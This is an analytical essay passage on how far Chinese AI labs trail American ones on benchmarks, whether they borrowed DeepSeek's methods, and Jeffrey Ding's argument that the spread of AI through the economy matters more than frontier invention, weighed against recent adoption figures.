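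Two companies better known for other products have also released AI models. Xiaomi, the phone maker, started its MiMo series in 2025 and had the second most used model in that August ranking. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the open-weight models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook in October. Meituan, the food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and it was among OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Usage is a poor guide to ability, because developers favor cheap models. LongCat's training matters more than its usage, because Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips rather than Nvidia's.

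### The distance to the leading American models

CAISI measures the gap in months. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and looks for an older American model with the same ability. By this method, V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that comparison, had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. GLM-5.2 did a little better in June, matching a model from the previous December.

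DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, and V4 Pro did worse on several of these. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern for open-weight models in general, which were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions tend to leak into the training data.

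Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first proprietary model with an equal score to the release of each open-weight model's weights. R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. By 3 December the last figure had grown to 93, because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the gap between the labs themselves is wider.

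How far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leading model depends heavily on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the older Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Days later, Artificial Analysis revised the index so that 60 percent of it relied on private questions or answers, and the gap grew from 3 points to 12. Part of that increase may come from the scientific research tasks that make up 15 percent of the new index, rather than from the private material. In Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi trailed Opus by 25 points on an early version of those tasks. A similar gap on the new version would account for nearly 4 of the 9 extra points.

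Chinese models do not do badly on every private test. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Maintainers of real software projects set the test's standard for whether a code change is acceptable.

Chinese models rank lower in votes by ordinary users than on most tests. Arena ranks models by votes from people who compare two anonymous answers. Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena when K3 came out in July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). By late November, K3 was 22nd and still the highest-ranked Chinese model, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). In cybersecurity, British and American government testers had already placed K3 significantly below the newest leading models in July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's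 Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The 2026 estimates place the best Chinese models roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. In January 2025, participants in the Shixiang meeting had put the gap at three to nine months. China as a whole has therefore not gained much on the United States, but several Chinese companies are now as close as only one or two were then.

### Existing ability or borrowed methods

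All of this is what we would expect if DeepSeek were representative. But DeepSeek released its weights and explained its methods, so its rivals may have succeeded later either because they already had the ability or because they learned it from DeepSeek.

The best evidence that the ability already existed comes from models that DeepSeek could not have influenced in this way. Tsinghua University researchers founded Z.ai in 2019, and it released its first GLM model in March 2021, more than two years before DeepSeek existed. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, three months before V3. It was good enough that DeepSeek used Qwen models as the base for most of the small reasoning models it published alongside R1, training them further on R1's answers.

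Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, a still closer case, came out on 20 January 2025, the same day as R1. Moonshot reported that it matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Neither company could have copied the other's finished model, so two Chinese labs had independently worked out how to build a reasoning model within months of OpenAI showing that it could be done. Moonshot did not release k1.5's weights, which may partly explain why so few people outside China noticed. Both labs were following OpenAI, however, so k1.5 is evidence of a wider ability to catch up quickly rather than to open a new direction.

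Moonshot's Kimi K2 is the best evidence for borrowing. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes its architecture as inspired by DeepSeek's. K2 appeared more than six months after the V3 report, so Moonshot had time to adopt the design. Moonshot also added a new optimiser of its own (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights after each training step). According to ChinaTalk, Chinese engineers and executives also repeatedly credit DeepSeek's example for their decision to publish their models.

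Researchers who change labs also take methods with them, including practical knowledge that papers leave out. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 people who signed all five of DeepSeek's early papers, went on to lead Xiaomi's MiMo team, and rivals were reportedly luring others away with stock options in 2026. Xiaomi's rapid rise is therefore weaker evidence of independent ability than Alibaba's or Z.ai's. These departures do not seem to have broken up DeepSeek's core team, which still numbered 31 in the Hoover update, although that count may include people who were credited on a paper and have since left.

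Borrowing helps to explain how fast the others caught up, but it does not explain why so many of those who did were Chinese. DeepSeek published for the whole world. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading proprietary models, about twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The strongest American labs keep their weights private, so this is no measure of American ability. It does suggest that a lab needs a good deal more than DeepSeek's papers to build a model like Kimi. (Some Chinese labs may also have had help from distilling American models.)

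DeepSeek probably sped up advances that its Chinese rivals would have made anyway. In January 2025, at least one of them could build a reasoning model without its help. They were slower to make a very large model cheap to train and run, and they adopted much of DeepSeek's design to do so. DeepSeek's lead in China lasted less than a year, from the release of V3 in December 2024 to that of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025.

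### How analysts changed their views

According to ChinaTalk's December 2025 review, some people initially doubted that startups with less money could repeat what DeepSeek had done, but Moonshot "proved that wrong with K2 in July", and Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax followed. In August 2026 the technology analyst Zhao Saipo, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told Bloomberg that China's progress no longer looked like one company's chance breakthrough, and that the country now had a repeatable system for producing models close to the world's best.

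Xu did not withdraw his earlier argument, but much of what he saw in 2026 weakens it. DeepSeek's easy access to chips for experiments looks less unusual, since he found other labs that set aside half or more of their computing power for research. He also found labs that treated publishing very large models as "a quasi-religion". He noted that these labs belonged to conglomerates with plenty of other income, so a lab's rich parent need not be a hedge fund, as DeepSeek's is.

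Z.ai had no rich parent company. It took in $105 million in the year before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and it published the weights of GLM-5.2 five months after listing. A lab can evidently stay close to the frontier without a patient owner, though being first may still have required one.

The technology writer Yu Dawei argued in a guest commentary for Caixin, *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026), that the attention to DeepSeek was misplaced from the start. By September 2025 ByteDance's Doubao app had 172 million monthly users and DeepSeek's had 145 million. User numbers are weak evidence of who can build the best model, but Yu also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thought ByteDance might be only six months behind the frontier. Researchers also told Xu that they feared ByteDance's Seed lab more than any other competitor.

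*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that three American companies contest the frontier while dozens of Chinese ones produce competitive models, so China would stay near the frontier even if one or two failed. Gul supports this with usage figures and ByteDance's success in video, but "dozens" is too high because it counts every company with its own family of models. In the independent rankings of 2026, closer to eight or nine Chinese companies have strong language models, and perhaps four have led the others. That is still more than enough for China to stay near the frontier without DeepSeek.

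The remaining sceptics mostly accept this breadth but doubt the labs' originality. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese companies had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier. He runs a competitor, but Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, was hardly more optimistic that month. Lin put the chance of Chinese companies overtaking American ones at no more than 20 percent, arguing that they use their computing power to deliver products while American labs have enough to spare for exploration.

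## Jeffrey Ding's distinction between inventing and spreading AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks a country's gains from AI depend far more on how many ordinary businesses learn to use it well than on who builds the best models, which was Lin's subject. Ding has written ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, since 2017. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is a history of how past industrial revolutions changed which country led the world economy. If he is right, resolving the disputes about DeepSeek's origins would not be enough to determine how much China will gain from AI.

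### From invention to diffusion

In an interview with The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, Ding divided technological change into three phases. Invention is the initial breakthrough, innovation is its first practical application, and diffusion is the spread of that application among users. When comparing countries, he mostly refers to their *innovation capacity*, the ability to produce advances that are new to the world, and their *diffusion capacity*, the ability to spread and adopt advances across an economy. A country whose diffusion capacity is well below its innovation capacity has a *diffusion deficit*.

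Ding accepts that being first can matter a great deal for some products, such as new drugs. He thinks it matters much less for a *general-purpose technology*, which keeps improving, has uses in many sectors, and brings its full benefits only once those sectors have changed to suit it. Electricity is his usual example. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the central steam engine with an electric dynamo that drove the same shafts and belts. They gained much more when they powered each machine separately and rearranged the factory accordingly. In the South China Morning Post's January interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that electrification raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo.

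The rest of his argument follows from this slowness. No country can keep every advance in a field as broad as electricity or AI to itself, so several advanced economies will be at or near the frontier. The country that gains most is the one where the most firms make the tedious changes, which takes many competent engineers. Ding told Kaiser Kuo, in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), that leadership depends less on brilliant Silicon Valleys than on the channels connecting them to places like Iowa City.

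Ding's historical cases fit this argument well. Before the First World War, the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, yet it overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to the United States training more mechanical engineers. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but adopted computers more slowly than the United States and never caught up. However, three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and Ding chose to focus on skills while acknowledging that wealth, competition between firms and common technical standards, among other factors, also speed up adoption.

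### The Soviet Union, 1950–70

Ding uses the Soviet Union as a warning. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, for a time trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States, and by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. American scholars and officials saw it as a rising technological power. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, a September 2024 Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, Ding argues that they had measured the wrong thing, since Soviet productivity growth was slowing by the 1970s.

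Ding cites a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology that ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. The CIA similarly concluded in 1969 that the average technology in use in every major Soviet industry was behind that of the United States or Western Europe. Ding partly blames central planning, under which factories could meet production targets for a new technology but smaller firms had little reason to want it.

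China in 2026 has a Soviet-style diffusion problem only if its firms also lack reasons to adopt new technology. That seems doubtful in AI, where four of China's largest technology companies cut their prices soon after DeepSeek did in 2024. Ding also credits China with leaving more technology policy to provincial and local governments. The Soviet case therefore shows only that a country can lead in spectacular firsts and still lag in ordinary use. Ding has separate evidence on whether China does.

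### The evidence on China

Ding set out most of this evidence in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. He sorted the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index into those that measure innovation capacity and those associated with diffusion capacity, then averaged each country's rankings within each group. He added a United Nations index of access to and use of information technology, and a count of universities able to train AI engineers.

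| Measure | China | United States | Year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 | 2020 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 | 2020 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 83rd | 16th | 2017 |
| Universities with an author at a leading AI conference | 29 | 159 | 2020–21 |

China ranks almost level with the United States on innovation and about 20 places behind on diffusion. But the United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so some of China's 33-place drop between the two may come from the choice of indicators. Ding's innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. A country of 1.4 billion people can do well on both even if the rest of its universities and firms are weak, and Ding thinks such measures overstate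 China's strength. Because size helps on these indicators, the deficit may largely reflect China's huge population and middling average income, and Ding gives lower income as one of the simpler explanations for slow adoption.

Ding's most direct evidence on AI is his count of universities that employ at least one researcher who has published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. He chose this low threshold because he wanted to know how many universities could train an average AI engineer, and China had few beyond the famous ones. Universities and companies also worked together less in China. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers coauthored by universities and companies as Chinese researchers did.

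Conference papers are a poor measure of teaching, however. Ding told The Wire China about Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who went on to run an automated warehouse for an Alibaba-controlled logistics company. Ding considers people like Yuan the most important talent for diffusion. But vocational schools are unlikely to have authors at leading AI conferences, so Ding's own measure would probably miss schools like Yuan's.

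### What DeepSeek can and cannot tell us

The evidence of China's innovation capacity includes DeepSeek's models, the success of Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the finding that most of DeepSeek's authors had only ever had Chinese affiliations. DeepSeek recruits mainly from top universities, the part of the Chinese system that Ding never doubted. Even if DeepSeek is representative and China could produce ten more labs as good, a furniture factory in an inland province might still have nobody who can connect a model to its ordering system.

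Ding says the capacities to invent and spread AI are related. A country that pioneers a technique has a head start in using it, and some of the necessary know-how is hard to learn from abroad. Having many strong labs should therefore help diffusion somewhat, but Ding claims it helps much less than most people assume.

He has also made a claim about innovation that DeepSeek does test. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 essay he wrote with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, looked at 26 Chinese language models and found them well behind American ones. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, he said the essay had shown that China was "still very much a fast follower". The episode came out on 19 December 2024, one week before DeepSeek released V3.

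"Well behind" no longer describes the best Chinese models. "Fast follower" is still more accurate, since those models trail by months. DeepSeek's own paper on V4 put the model three to six months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes that estimate but says the real gap felt longer. The essay had attributed China's lag to a shortage of good Chinese text, limited access to chips and the burden of censoring a chatbot's answers. By December 2024, Ding already thought the shortage of text had eased.

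Ding said in the same podcast that Chinese labs were getting close to American ones on many measures, but that China still trailed significantly in adopting cloud computing and industrial software. His argument about the diffusion deficit already allowed for a lab like DeepSeek, so V3 and R1 did not refute it.

### Ding on DeepSeek since 2025

DeepSeek's fame led to what looked like rapid diffusion. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a nationwide push to use its models in places from hospitals to local governments. Ding gave a different assessment later that year in an issue of his ChinAI newsletter titled *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, about "the reality of China's DeepSeek adoption".

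Many of these organisations bought an "all-in-one machine", a computer sold with a DeepSeek model already installed. In ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, published early in 2026, Ding summarised reporting on these machines by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Some ran only small distilled models. Buyers often could not update the software without new hardware, and many had bought the machines mainly for publicity. Others gave up because they lacked the technical staff to maintain the system. Leiphone judged that the trend had ended after four months.

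This is good evidence for Ding because the model was free but the skills to use it were scarce, which is the obstacle his theory predicts. But the evidence concerns only one product. Caixin Global's *Year in Review DeepSeek's Breakout Rewrites US-China AI Race* (2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba quickly added DeepSeek's models to their cloud services, so an organisation that gave up on its machine could have kept using DeepSeek through those services.

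Elsewhere Ding has used DeepSeek mostly as an example of what he thinks people overrate. In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for the American think tank RAND, he argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to build artificial general intelligence when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". He repeated the argument in the January 2026 interview, where he named DeepSeek and OpenAI as frontier labs. He said the way to judge diffusion is to look at whether their breakthroughs reach small and medium-sized businesses in Qinghai, a poor inland province, or in Iowa. That spring he also wrote two newsletter issues about DeepSeek, one of them on the release of V4.

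His fullest recent statement came that May, when Anthropic published a paper warning that China might draw level in AI by 2028. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding rejected the idea that China will win on adoption if its models are nearly as good as American ones. He pointed out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, although Alibaba is one of the world's large cloud providers, so a country can have a strong firm and still use its product relatively little. He also listed Chinese dependence on distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions, but he mainly questioned whether a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle book piracy claims should be complaining. That question has no bearing on how much Chinese labs learned from Claude.

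### Objections

Ding's main figures are old. The 83rd-place ranking comes from a 2017 report, and he was still citing it in the present tense seven years later. All the figures in the table predate ChatGPT. Chinese universities could offer an AI major only from 2018, so the first students to complete a four-year AI degree graduated after his count of universities ended. Ding said in 2023 that it was too early to judge these efforts, which was fair at the time, but the count is now a weak guide to 2026. The half-rate for cloud computing is more recent, though he gives no date.

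Using language models may also take different skills from using earlier technologies. A clerk can ask a chatbot for help in plain Chinese, but installing industrial software takes a specialist. When the host of the New Bazaar podcast raised this, Ding agreed that adopting AI might be more of a communication exercise. He still expected engineers to matter, because they turn good practice into standard procedures that others can follow.

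Open-weight models also complicate Ding's argument. He told The Wire China that firms in poorer regions have less to spend on inputs such as cloud services and industrial software, and DeepSeek has made one important input nearly free. *AI juggernaut*, an article on the Chinese industry, credits the company with lowering costs and turning attention from building models to applying them. This should speed up adoption if money was the obstacle, though the all-in-one machines suggest it was only part of the problem. American firms benefit too, since anyone can download the weights. Ding notes that Perplexity, an American AI search company, offers its subscribers one of Moonshot's models. Cheap Chinese models could therefore raise adoption in both countries and leave the gap between them unchanged.

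Some Chinese scientists hold nearly the opposite view of their country's strengths. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, academic director of a leading brain research centre, discussed the lessons of the DeepSeek "frenzy" in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Liberation Daily* (CSET's *Mu-ming Poo*, translated by a Georgetown University centre). He regards practical use as China's historic strength. Many Western observers agree, and point to electric cars, drones and high-speed rail.

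Ding has answered the general view, though he has not replied to Poo by name. He thinks it relies on a few striking successes of two kinds. Some are projects that the government can order and pay for, such as railways. Others are cheap consumer services, such as mobile payments, which spread quickly where few people had credit cards. Productivity depends more on thousands of businesses each deciding that a new system is worth the cost. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test. If every Chinese success in adoption counts as an exception, critics need to know in advance what would count against him, and the obvious candidate is widespread, lasting use of AI by small private firms.

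Finally, AI may spread faster than electricity did. Ding says the most common objection in American national security circles is that AI systems could soon build better ones, giving one country the equivalent of a hundred million programmers before the slow process he describes gets going. In 2024 he thought neither side was definitely right. In May 2026 he was less patient with the objection, and cited an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they had to spend every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and he expected a whole economy to find such adjustments much harder.

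One reader reasonably commented on the article that Ding was not taking seriously how fast AI might improve. The Friday clean-ups were a problem with particular models, and better models may need fewer of them. If AI can eventually do much of the reorganising itself, a shortage of engineers will hold a country back less, and access to the best models and enough chips will matter more. In that case, DeepSeek would be better evidence of China's prospects than Ding allows.

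### Recent figures on adoption

In the most common comparison of the two countries, 42.8 percent of people in China use generative AI, against 54.6 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body that counted 602 million users in December 2025 and divided by the whole population, including small children and the very old. The American figure comes from an August 2025 survey by economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who asked only adults aged 18 to 64.

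China has roughly 900 million working-age people. If they make up four fifths of the country's generative AI users, about 53 percent of them use the technology, and the 12-point headline gap nearly disappears. The four fifths is a guess, but the headline gap is almost certainly too large. This fits Ding's theory well enough, since he has always said consumer technology spreads fast in China.

The growth in business use is hard to reconcile with Ding's description of AI's spread in China as "slow". According to *AI juggernaut*, the consulting firm Gartner found that the share of surveyed companies in Greater China using generative AI rose from about 8 percent in June 2024 to 43 percent within a year. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a July 2025 study from a German think tank, also describes local adoption of language models as high, although hardware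 problems still hindered wider deployment.

The jump is easier to reconcile with "shallow". The share of companies using AI doesn't measure how much of their work has changed. By the same measure, a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with a dynamo but kept the old belts would have counted as an adopter of electricity, decades before the gains arrived. The all-in-one machines were also on sale during those months, so some of the 43 percent may have been buyers who soon gave up on them. We would learn more from a second survey asking the same companies what they still used than from the jump itself.

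The Chinese government has made diffusion official policy. Caixin Global reports that in August 2025 the State Council set targets under its "AI+" programme for AI adoption in six key sectors to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Ding had complained in The Wire China that Chinese leaders were preoccupied with innovation and had drawn the wrong lessons from past industrial revolutions. They have since moved towards his position, at least on paper.

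There is a decent case that the programme will work. Ding says that China sometimes gets ahead when the state can mandate a technology and is willing to bear the cost. A co-author of the political economist Meg Rithmire, interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School, argues that a lead in language models does not automatically bring a lead in using AI in the physical world. In this view, spreading AI widely takes a whole system in which central guidance passes down through local governments and state investors fund applications, and China has such a system. The interviewee shares Ding's belief that diffusion decides the outcome, but sees state direction as an advantage, whereas Ding thinks it could hamper diffusion.

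The counterargument is that officials can order a company to buy AI much more easily than they can make it useful there. A percentage target rewards purchases, so the hospitals and local governments that bought DeepSeek machines for publicity would have counted towards it. Much will depend on how local governments carry out the plan. They will address the weakness Ding identified if they help small firms hire and train people who can adapt the models, but if they mostly subsidise equipment, China could reach 70 percent in 2027 with many systems that few people use.
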